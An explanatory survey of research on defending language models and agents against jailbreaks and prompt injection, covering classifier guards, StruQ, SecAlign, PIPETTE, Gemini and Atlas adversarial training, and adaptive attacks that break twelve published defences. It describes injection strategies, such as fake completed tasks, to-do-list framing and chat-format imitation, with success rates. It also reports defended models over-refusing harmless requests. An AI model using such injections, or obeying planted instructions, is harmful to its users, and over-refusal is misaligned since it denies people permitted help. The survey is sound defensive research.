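*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, trains classifiers on synthetic data to guard against jailbreaks. The developers first write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about which content is allowed and which is forbidden. Language models use the rules to generate examples of both kinds, and the developers train two classifiers on them, one to check what the user sends and the other to check what the model writes. If the rules change, the developers can generate new examples and train the classifiers again.

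The main target is the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to many different forbidden questions. People spent thousands of hours looking for one. A language model graded each answer against a list of topics that a useful answer would cover, and the answer had to cover a minimum number of them. This standard is stricter than that of the HarmBench judge, which counts any clear attempt to answer.

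*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic et al., 2026) describes the successor to Constitutional Classifiers. Its "exchange classifier" reads the model's reply together with the conversation that led to it, since a reply can look harmless by itself. Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of computation, so a lighter first check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more computationally demanding one. The system also uses probes, which are small classifiers that read the activations the model has already computed. With these changes, it needs 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier alone. It refuses 0.05% of production traffic.

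Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system, and UK and US government institutes tested versions of it. The hours measure effort rather than success rate, so they can't be compared with the ASRs of R2D2 or MixAT. They still provide information that a low ASR on 40 requests doesn't, because skilled people can change their approach when an attack fails.

### Detecting and limiting over-refusal

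Standard ability tests can miss over-refusal. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Zephyr-7B scored 56.2% without any defence and 56.1% with R2D2, but the R2D2 model answered only a third of the harmless requests in XSTest. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that testers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the markers that surround a user's message in a real conversation, but measure safety with it. When the researchers ran MMLU with the template, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 questions, their own version of Zephyr refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none.

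They also wrote 40 harmless requests in the terse, commanding style of HarmBench, and R2D2 answered 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but complied when they asked politely. Polite wording could also get it to answer harmful requests. The model had partly learned to refuse a style of writing, which makes it less useful to ordinary users and easy for attackers to bypass.

A test for over-refusal needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in substance as well as style. Dékány and colleagues' CAT model answered 95% of the 40 harmless commands but only half of the requests in XSTest. A developer who ran only the first test would have thought the model rarely refused harmless requests.

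Trainers can limit over-refusal by adding more ordinary conversations, weakening the attacks or capping the terms in the loss function that deal with harmful requests. Dékány and colleagues also tried a method that takes less compute and works after training. Their training effects were stored in a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the original ones, so they could scale them up or down. For MixAT on Zephyr-7B, a factor between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness and reduced utility only a little. Above 1, over-refusal became a serious problem.

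A low refusal rate on real traffic doesn't rule out a high one on XSTest, because most people never ask anything that looks dangerous. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmless but resembles a harmful one. A guard that wrongly refused half of those, and nothing else, would refuse 0.05% of all traffic, the rate Cunningham and colleagues report. The wrongful refusals would fall almost entirely on a few groups, such as nurses asking about overdoses or security staff asking about malware.

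## Training agents to ignore injected instructions

Refusal, the usual answer to a jailbreak, doesn't work for an agent that finds planted instructions in an email, because its user still needs the task done. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, set three requirements for a trained agent:

1. It does not carry out the injected task (measured by the ASR).
2. It still completes the user's task when the data contains an attack (utility under attack).
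3. It completes about as many tasks on clean data as it did before the training (benign utility).

A defence can block attacks and preserve benign utility but still stop an agent from completing many of its users' tasks under attack. PromptGuard, a classifier that screens the data an agent reads, throws away everything it flags. In tests by He and colleagues on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, an attack that imitates chat formatting succeeded in only 0.24% of cases. Benign utility was 63.92%, slightly higher than without the classifier. But under attack the agent completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks, about half as many as with no defence, because the classifier removed legitimate data along with the injection.

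He et al. count a user's task as completed even if the agent also did what the attacker wanted, whereas AgentDojo's measure of utility under attack excludes such cases. By the looser count, one undefended model completed 97.5% of its users' tasks under an attack that succeeded 70% of the time. Their measure is therefore informative only alongside the attack success rate.

### How AgentDojo builds its tests

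Debenedetti and colleagues made AgentDojo's 629 security cases by combining every user task in an environment with every attacker's task there:

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

In one banking pair from the AgentDojo benchmark, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. The injection is inside realistic data that the agent has to read for its task, such as the body of an email. Some tasks take up to 18 tool calls. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that the benchmark has since grown to more than 900 pairs. The paper also notes that AgentDojo checks whether an agent can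 do the attacker's task when a user asks for it directly.

That check is useful because an agent can resist an attack simply by being unable to complete the attacker's task. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Weaker models often followed the injection but then failed to do what the attacker wanted. Attacks rarely worked when the attacker wanted something unusually sensitive, such as an emailed authentication code.

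### Separating instructions from data

Language models normally receive the developer's instructions and outside data as one piece of text. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two, much as engineers had done to fix a similar weakness in telephone networks. The signal that a caller had hung up used to travel over the same channel as the caller's voice, so people got free calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into the handset, until engineers eventually separated the signals from the voice.

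In StruQ, a program puts the instruction and the data in separate sections before passing them to the model. It marks the sections with reserved tokens and deletes anything in the data that imitates those markers. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, since removing one marker could join the pieces of another.

The model then has to learn to follow instructions only in the first section. Chen and colleagues took a standard collection of instructions and answers and changed it as follows:

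- They left half of the examples alone, to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.
- In a quarter, they added an unrelated instruction to the end of the data.
- In the last quarter, they added a fake answer and then a new instruction, so that the first task seemed to be over.

Examples without a data section stayed unchanged, because an outsider would have nowhere to put an injection. The correct output was always the answer to the original instruction. If x is the input and y<sub>w</sub> is that answer, training lowers −log p(y<sub>w</sub> | x), the ordinary loss on an attacked example.

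StruQ worked very well against handwritten attacks. On Llama-7B, it reduced the success rate of a fake answer with the correct section markers from 96% to zero. No handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time on either of the two models tested, and the models' general usefulness hardly changed. StruQ was less effective against automated attacks, reducing TAP's success rate on Llama-7B from 97% to 9% but GCG's only from 97% to 58%.

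Many of the TAP attacks that Chen and colleagues generated were related to the user's request. For a model asked to navigate to Hollywood, TAP wrote an injection telling it to print "hacked" to signal that it had arrived. StruQ's training examples contained only injected instructions unrelated to the request, so the models may have partly learned to ignore abrupt changes of subject.

### Training on a right and a wrong answer

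In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) traced part of the weakness to StruQ's training loss. When a classifier has ten labels, making the right one more likely makes the others less likely overall. But a language model can produce an enormous number of answers, so making the right one more likely may barely lower the probability of the answer the attacker wants.

Their method, SecAlign, therefore trains on two answers to each attacked input. The preferred answer, y<sub>w</sub>, follows the user's instruction, and the rejected answer, y<sub>l</sub>, follows the injection. The loss comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method developers also use to train models towards answers that people prefer:

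$$\ln\left(1+e^{-\beta\,(g(y_w)-g(y_l))}\right)$$

Here g is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, measured against a frozen copy of the original model, and β is 0.1. At first g is zero for both answers, so the loss is 0.69. If training lowers the log-probability of the rejected answer by 20 and leaves that of the preferred answer unchanged, the loss falls to 0.13. Lowering it by another 20 brings the loss to 0.02. The incentive to suppress the rejected answer therefore weakens as training succeeds. By contrast, the corresponding term in continuous adversarial training had no lower limit, so its developers had to add a threshold.

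Building the preference pairs takes no human labour. Each injected instruction comes from another example in the same dataset, and that example's existing answer becomes the rejected answer.

SecAlign doesn't search for the worst input. GCG takes more than half an hour per example, so Chen and colleagues replaced the inner maximum with simple attacks written before training began. In nine cases out of ten, they just added an instruction to the end of the data. The resulting models still withstood far stronger attacks than they had trained on. The table shows the highest ASR among three automated attacks, including GCG:

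| Defence | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 97% |
| StruQ | 27% | 45% |
| SecAlign | 1% | 8% |

Chen and colleagues took this as a hint that language models might be easier to secure than image classifiers. But the test was narrow. It used 208 short tasks with no tools, and the injection, which told the model to print "Hacked", came at the end of the data, as the injections had in training.

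### A defence that ignored the user

The position of the injections in training mattered a great deal. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with injections only at the end of the data, then tested it on AgentDojo. In one task, the user asked the agent to read a file of notices from a landlord and adjust the rent payment. The model returned an empty reply because it had learned to ignore whichever instruction came last, which here was the user's request, after the developer's instructions in the system message.

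Meta-SecAlign, the revised method, puts about half of the injections at the beginning of the data. It also trains on the original model's own answers, whereas SecAlign used answers from an existing collection, written by an older model. The model's response to the clean input becomes the preferred answer, and its response to the injection alone becomes the rejected one.

On AgentDojo, the model needed both changes:

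| Position of injections | Source of answers | Benign utility | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| End | Same model | 15.5% | 0% |
| Beginning or end | Older model | 15.5% | 0% |
| Beginning or end | GPT-5 | 57.7% | 7.7% |
| Beginning or end | Same model | 84.5% | 1.9% |

The two models with a perfect ASR could barely perform their intended tasks. GPT-5's answers were good, but the model trained on them was easier to hijack than the one trained on its own answers, with an ASR of 36.2% compared with 4.0% on SEP, another injection benchmark. Chen and colleagues suggest that when the answers come from another model, some of the training goes into imitating that model's style instead of learning to resist attacks.

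The best defended model completed far more ordinary tasks than the undefended one, which is odd because learning to ignore injections shouldn't make an agent that much better at clean tasks. Something else, perhaps the way the test presented its messages, may have lowered the undefended model's score, so the 84.5% is weak evidence that the defence improves an agent. When He and colleagues tested the smaller, eight-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, it did worse than the original model, completing 29.90% of clean AgentDojo tasks compared with 40.21%.

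### Rewarding the whole task

StruQ and SecAlign train a model on single answers, but an agent may make a mistake early in a task and only do harm many steps later. With reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the whole task in a simulated environment and receives a reward at the end. He and colleagues describe a simple reward for attacked tasks:

$$r=\Phi_{\text{user}}\times(1-\Phi_{\text{attacker}})$$

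Each Φ is 1 if a program confirms that the agent completed that party's task and 0 if not. On clean tasks, the reward is just Φ<sub>user</sub>. There are four possible outcomes when a user asks an agent to pay a bill and an injection tells it to pay the attacker:

| What the agent does | User's task | Injected task | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays only the bill | Done | Not done | 1 |
| Pays the bill and the attacker | Done | Done | 0 |
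| Quits | Not done | Not done | 0 |
| Pays only the attacker | Not done | Done | 0 |

Quitting does much less harm than paying the attacker, but it earns the same reward. The usual training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the agent attempt each task several times and compares each reward with the group's average. If one attempt out of six succeeds, its reward is about 2.2 standard deviations above the average. The other five rewards are about 0.45 standard deviations below it, whether the agent quit or paid the attacker, so training discourages both equally. If all six attempts fail, their rewards are the same and the agent learns nothing from them.

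Giving partial credit for quitting would separate the two failures, but it would also give attackers a way to disable the agent. If quitting earned 0.5, an agent with less than an even chance of finishing safely would do best to quit, so anyone could stop it by sending an email that looked suspicious enough.

He et al. suggest that reinforcement learning may still reduce benign utility somewhat because the agent gets only a single score per attempt. That score never directly rewards quitting, but it also doesn't identify which of the agent's many decisions caused a failure, so training can discourage harmless steps along with the bad one.

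### Google DeepMind's training of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used adversarial training on a commercial model. The attacker plants text in data that Gemini will read and tries to make the model send out private information, such as a passport number. Of the three automated attacks used, TAP and Actor Critic write injections in natural language, while Beam Search adds random-looking tokens. A highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0 without defences cost less than $10 to create.

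They built the training data for Gemini 2.5 in three steps:

1. They created a wide range of conversations involving different tools, requests and private information.
2. They used the automated attacks to produce thousands of injections that worked, and added them to these conversations.
3. To get correct responses, they put a warning in the prompt telling the model not to expose private information. They kept only responses that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked.

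Gemini 2.5 then learned from these responses through supervised training, and Google DeepMind added reinforcement learning. To see whether the protection would extend to new tools, the developers included the email tool in the training data and left out the calendar tool. They then ran the attacks afresh against the new model:

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
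|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The attack success rate fell by an average of 47 percentage points. Beam Search almost stopped working, even with the calendar tool, but TAP was still highly effective with that tool. Gemini 2.5 is also more capable than Gemini 2.0, and Shi and colleagues think this probably made the natural-language attacks more effective. The table therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

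The trained model appeared much more robust against older attacks. On 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though these prompts used tools left out of the training. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had tested only these attacks.

The warning used to produce correct responses was also a strong defence on its own. It reduced TAP's success rate with the calendar tool to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and to 6.2% on the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5. In this scenario, adding a few sentences to the prompt reduced the attack's success rate far more than adversarial training alone. But a warning against exposing private information could interfere when a user wants the agent to share such information with someone they trust.

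Shi and colleagues report that adversarial training did not noticeably harm Gemini's other abilities. Their main evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard. This rules out a large loss, but measuring a small one would require comparing the model with a version trained without adversarial training.

### OpenAI's training loop for Atlas

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the attacker that produced the resignation letter. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator shows how the Atlas agent would respond, including its reasoning and every action. The attacker can revise the injection and try again several times before committing to a final version. This feedback gives it much more information than a single success or failure would. OpenAI reports that the attacker found ways to steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or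 even hundreds of steps, including strategies that OpenAI's human red team had not found.

When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent on it, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. In December 2025, the company announced that an agent trained this way had reached all Atlas users. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards, and can imitate attacks it sees outside the company.

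Repeating the search after each update should keep the training attacks from becoming outdated, a problem that weakened MixAT when its developers generated every attack in advance. OpenAI's announcement gives no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't judge how much the agent improved. OpenAI thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

OpenAI also trains its models to rank instructions by their source, including on the program-graded tasks from its 2026 work. Tests of earlier models with this kind of training gave very different results. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues found that a simple injection telling the model to ignore its previous instructions succeeded 1% of the time against GPT-4o mini. In tests by He and colleagues, five static attacks succeeded an average of 47.29% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI had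 also trained to rank instructions, when it ran as an agent on AgentDojo. The models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but a good result on single messages is not enough to show that an agent is safe.

### When a more successful attacker doesn't help

An automated attacker usually learns to succeed as often as possible. He et al. tested whether a high success rate also makes an attacker useful for training a defence. They ran two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 task pairs from the AgentDyn benchmark. They collected every successful injection from each attacker and trained agents on each collection, using either supervised training or the reward described above.

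They then tested the agents on 40 pairs from AgentDojo, using three attacks that had played no part in the training. One was the static attack that imitates chat formatting, called ChatInject. The others were TAP and a genetic search, which adapt their injections over about 250 attempts per pair. The table gives the highest of the three ASRs, along with results for PIPETTE-Red, the attacker He and colleagues built themselves:

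| Agent and measure | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: training pairs broken | 33.39% | 68.75% | 70.54% |
| Test ASR after reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Test ASR after supervised training | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B: training pairs broken | 25.18% | 27.32% | 41.07% |
| Test ASR after reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Test ASR after supervised training | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

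PISmith broke about twice as many training pairs as RL-Hammer, but training on its injections protected the agent less. After Qwen3-4B was trained with reinforcement learning, attackers hijacked the version trained on PISmith's injections in 47.5% of tests, compared with 27.5% for the version trained on RL-Hammer's.

These figures correspond to 19 and 11 successful attacks on only 40 test pairs, and their 95% confidence intervals (about 33–62% and 16–43%) overlap. The other three comparisons between PISmith and RL-Hammer differ by only one or two pairs, and one of them favours PISmith. The experiment therefore supports the claim that training against an attacker that breaks more tasks doesn't guarantee a more robust agent, but it doesn't show that this makes the agent less robust.

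All these ASRs also come from unusually vulnerable cases, because He and colleagues chose the 40 pairs from those on which static attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B. This selection made good use of a resource-intensive test, but the percentages don't estimate how often attacks would succeed across AgentDojo as a whole.

### Rewarding new strategies

He and colleagues think the existing attackers suffer from mode collapse, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning settles on a narrow set of outputs. An attacker that finds a working strategy can keep earning high rewards by repeating it. RL-Hammer and PISmith both encourage variety, but they measure it by wording, so an attacker can score well by rephrasing an injection or adding irrelevant text. Thousands of differently worded injections may then teach the agent to resist only a few strategies.

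To measure variety in the strategies, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. One strategy is to claim that the user's task is finished and then give new instructions. Another is to present the attacker's task as an item on a to-do list, so it looks like part of the existing work.

They converted these descriptions into lists of numbers, called vectors, and used a technique called dictionary learning to find 32 basic patterns. Each description is then roughly a combination of a few of these patterns. In symbols, the technique looks for a dictionary D and a set of weights Γ that minimise

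$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|X-D\Gamma\|^2+\alpha\|\Gamma\|_1$$

where X holds the descriptions. The first term measures how badly the patterns reproduce them, and the second penalises using many patterns at once. To score a new injection, another language model judges how fully the closest patterns explain it. This explainability score runs from 0 for a new strategy to 1 for a familiar one.

If an attacker keeps finding new strategies, its dictionary should explain unseen attacks better as training continues. For RL-Hammer, the average score on unseen ChatInject attacks levelled off at about 0.20 with Qwen3-4B and 0.35 with Llama-8B. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the early rounds.

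PIPETTE-Red therefore adds a coverage reward:

$$r_{\text{cov}}=\Phi_{\text{attacker}}\times(1-\text{explainability score})$$

A successful attack with a score of 0.9 receives a reward of only 0.1, while one with a score of 0.2 receives 0.8. A failed attack receives nothing, so the attacker can't get a reward by writing nonsense. PIPETTE-Red rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps and keeps the old strategies in it, so the attacker can't benefit from reusing them. Its dictionaries eventually reached scores of about 0.60 and 0.77 on the unseen attacks.

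Agents trained on PIPETTE-Red's injections had the lowest attack success rate in all four settings. This is better evidence that variety helps than the comparison between PISmith and RL-Hammer, because the differences all point the same way and some are larger. But PIPETTE-Red also broke the most training pairs and collected the most injections, so variety may not be the only reason for the result. He et al. acknowledge that they have not isolated the effect of variety or checked the language model's scores against human judgements.

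### Keeping the agent useful

Supervised training on the attackers' injections made agents more robust than reinforcement learning with the simple reward did, but it often made them much less useful. The undefended Llama-8B completed 40.21% of clean AgentDojo tasks, compared with 15.46% after supervised training on RL-Hammer's injections and 29.90% after reinforcement learning on them. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore come from agents no longer being competent enough to carry out the attacker's task. Training on PIPETTE-Red's more varied injections also reduced usefulness less, with the model completing 29.90% of clean tasks after supervised training and 35.05% after reinforcement learning.

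He and colleagues made two additions to reinforcement learning to reduce the loss further. First, the agent learns to make two checks in its reasoning before it acts. It looks for instructions in the latest data, then confirms that each planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised. The data may provide information for that goal, such as the amount on a bill, but it can't authorise a new goal.

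The second addition gives feedback on individual tokens. During training, the developers know exactly where the injection is. They can therefore compare how likely the agent would be to produce each token y after a note z<sup>+</sup>, telling it to ignore the injection, and after a note z<sup>−</sup>, telling it to follow the injection:

$$r_{\text{token}}(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid \text{context},z^+)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid \text{context},z^-)}$$

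Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability under the agent in training. Suppose the agent writes the attacker's account number, and the number's first token has a probability of 0.01 after the safe note and 0.5 after the unsafe one. The token reward is then about −3.9. Training can discourage that token without treating everything else the agent did as equally bad. The agent gets neither note when it is in use, so it has to learn to behave as if it had seen the safe one.

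On Qwen3-4B, the additions improved every measure under the ChatInject attack:

| Training | ASR | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| Simple reward | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| With the two checks | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
| With checks and token rewards | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

The simple reward accounts for most of the fall in ASR and about half of the gain in utility under attack. The two checks account for most of the rest of that gain. The differences in benign utility are small. The full method completed only three more of the 97 clean tasks than the undefended agent, which is enough to meet the third requirement but not to show that the training made the agent better at clean tasks.

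### Results against adaptive attackers

He and colleagues then tested the complete method on three models, using the same 40 pairs and the two adaptive attacks. The table also includes earlier trained defences where available for the same model. One of these, SecOPD, trains an agent to act as a copy of it would on the same data without the injection.

| Model and defence | ASR, TAP | ASR, genetic search | Benign utility |
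|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, none | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.21% |
| Llama-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.90% |
| Llama-8B, PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 41.24% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.81% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.54% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.78% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, built-in training only | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.52% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.48% |

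The fall from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B is far too large to be chance. The remaining risk is less certain, since four successes in 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 23%. On Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE also lowered the share of user tasks completed during TAP attacks, from 97.5% without a defence to 87.5%, which benign utility doesn't measure.

The attackers in these tests had limited resources. A four-billion-parameter model wrote the injections without instructions tailored to PIPETTE and stopped after about 250 attempts per pair. A larger model or a longer search might have found more weaknesses. The training and test benchmarks also share some tools and kinds of attack, such as transferring money to an attacker's account, so the test tasks were partly familiar.

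PIPETTE also runs its attacker only once, against the original agent, so its training data can't cover any weakness that the training creates. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps searching for attacks on each updated Atlas agent. He and colleagues leave further rounds to future work. They expect difficulty, because an attacker starting from the original model might succeed too rarely against the hardened agent to learn anything.

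## Testing a defence against attackers who adapt to it

A low attack success rate can mean that a defence works or that the attacker didn't try hard enough. PIPETTE's low rates, for example, came from tests with attackers of limited resources. Researchers have spent more than a decade learning to tell these two explanations apart, mostly by breaking each other's defences. Their experience suggests a procedure for judging a claim of robustness:

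1. Restate the threat model, and attack only within the limits the defender accepted.
2. Find out how the defence works, and design an attack for it.
3. Raise the attacker's budget until the success rate levels off. Then try a different kind of attack, because the first may simply be stuck.
4. Add human attackers.
5. Check the judge by reading full responses, including some that it marked as harmless.
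6. Report benign utility for the same version of the system.

A defence that survives these tests may still be weak. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking, which can spoil one-step training, also affects many other defences. The harmful changes still exist, but attacks such as PGD can no longer find them by following the gradient.

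Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest tenth before passing it to the classifier. Pixels at 0.42 and 0.421 both become 0.4. Such a tiny change has no effect on the loss, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to choose a direction. But an attacker with the usual budget of 8/255 can still raise the pixel from 0.42 to 0.451, which rounds to 0.5, and the classifier behind the rounding step is as easy to fool as before.

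Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the design of a defence. They found three causes and a way around each:

| What the defence does | Effect on the gradient | How the attacker gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a step such as rounding | Missing or wrong | Run the step normally, but compute the gradient as if it left the picture unchanged |
| Randomly alters the picture or the network | Different each time | Average the gradient over many random draws |
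| Passes the picture through a long chain of computations | Shrinks to nothing or explodes | Rewrite the problem in variables that bypass the chain |

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against attackers with full access to the model, and seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The tests used the threat model from each original paper. Under the new attacks, four of the seven defences had an accuracy of 0%, two had 5% and 9%, and one kept 55%. The adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues kept 47%, close to what its developers had reported, and its gradients seemed sound.

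Five warning signs suggest that a defence is masking its gradients:

- A one-step attack works better than one with many steps.
- An attacker who sees only the outputs does better than one with full access.
- Attacks fail on some pictures even when the attacker may change the pixels without limit.
- Random guessing finds harmful changes that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

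In each case, an attacker with more knowledge, computation or freedom does no better than one with less, which should not happen if the attack works properly. The defence that Mądry and colleagues criticised for implausibly high accuracy at a budget of 0.7 showed the third sign.

The five signs can reveal a bad test, but their absence doesn't prove that a test was good. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, describe how researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of the signs as free of masking. They argue that this is a mistake, especially for defences that add random noise to the network. Athalye and colleagues had also warned that the list might not cover every case.

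### AutoAttack, the standard test for images

Many researchers kept overestimating their defences even when they tried to follow published advice on testing. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blamed this on the need to tune each attack by hand. They built AutoAttack, which runs the same way on every classifier without tuning.

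One problem with ordinary PGD is its fixed step size. The loss often stops rising after a few steps, so running the attack for longer makes it look more thorough but doesn't make it stronger. AutoAttack's version starts with large steps, halves the step size when progress slows, and then continues from the best point found so far.

Another problem is the loss. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a score of 2 and two other labels scores of 1 and 0. Multiplying all three by 1,000 doesn't change the answer, but it makes the classifier so confident that the probability of a wrong label is about e^(−1000), which a computer rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then zero too. Croce and Hein's alternative divides the gap between the top two scores by the gap between the first and the third:

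$$-\frac{2-1}{2-0}=-\frac{2000-1000}{2000-0}=-0.5$$

The size of the scores cancels out, so a network can't hide its weaknesses by being overconfident.

AutoAttack consists of two of these improved PGD attacks, one for each loss, and two attacks of other kinds. One of the other two, Square Attack, queries the model up to 5,000 times and uses no gradients, so masking doesn't affect it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10% lower.

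They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. It is a fixed procedure, so someone could build a defence that defeats its four attacks but not others. RobustBench therefore also lists each model's lowest known accuracy, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes.

### Twelve defences for language models

No equivalent of AutoAttack exists for language models. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reviewed recent defences in October 2025. They found that developers mostly tested them on old collections of attacks or with generic automated attacks that used little compute. They considered this worse than how defences for image models were tested ten years earlier.

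They tested 12 defences with four families of attack. In all four, the attacker proposes a text, scores the result, keeps the best attempts and uses them to write new ones:

- Gradient attacks used GCG. Nasr and colleagues consider these unreliable on text and used them against only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trained a language model to write attacks. The attacker had read a description of the defence, and it made five attempts per session, seeing the response and a score after each.
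- Search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite promising attacks, with another model scoring them from 1 to 10. It stopped after 800 queries.
- More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but didn't know which defences were in use.

The table shows the highest success rate that Nasr and colleagues highlight for an automated attack on each defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the agent behind each of the four filters.

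| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the outside data as untrusted | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the data | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Trains the model's activations | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
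| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters the data | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters the data | Search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filters the data | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the data | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the data makes a model forget a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Above 80% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its actions | Search | 95% |

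The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker gave it, which was about as high with the defence as without it.

Meta-SecAlign's developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo. On the 80 AgentDojo pairs that Nasr and colleagues used, the static attack succeeded 5% of the time and the search attack 96%, so the choice of pairs explains very little of the rise from 2%. A model with no added defence can also look safe in a static test. GPT-5 Mini resisted the static attack in every case, but the search attack succeeded in 75%.

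When the attacker knew how the MELON defence worked, the search's success rate on a Llama model rose from 76% to 95%.

Tests with existing attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, as they did with circuit breakers. When Xu and colleagues tested the defence on Llama-3-8B with 13 existing attacks, it cut the success rate of ten by more than three-quarters. But an attack that Nasr and colleagues trained against it succeeded on every request.

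Nasr and colleagues left out one group of defences, in which the agent plans its tool calls before it reads any outside data. Text planted in that data can't change a plan that already exists, so the attack would certainly have failed in most of the chosen cases. They note that these defences suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. Their results are therefore strong evidence against defences that rely on a model or filter to recognise an attack, but they are no evidence against restricting what an agent can do.

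### People compared with automated search

The competition and the search attack shared 29 scenarios, each a combination of a defence, a model and a pair of tasks. The search succeeded in 69% of them. For each scenario, at least one person in the competition succeeded.

This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario while the search ran only once. Among the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would improve the search a good deal. The search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries, well before its limit, so a tester who looked only at its progress would have concluded that the remaining 31% of scenarios were secure.

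### Whether the attacks must be inside the training loop

Nasr and colleagues conclude that adversarial training has been shown to give meaningful robustness only when it optimises attacks against the current model inside the training loop, and only against the kinds of attack it optimises. They say that training on attacks prepared in advance fails quickly once attackers adapt.

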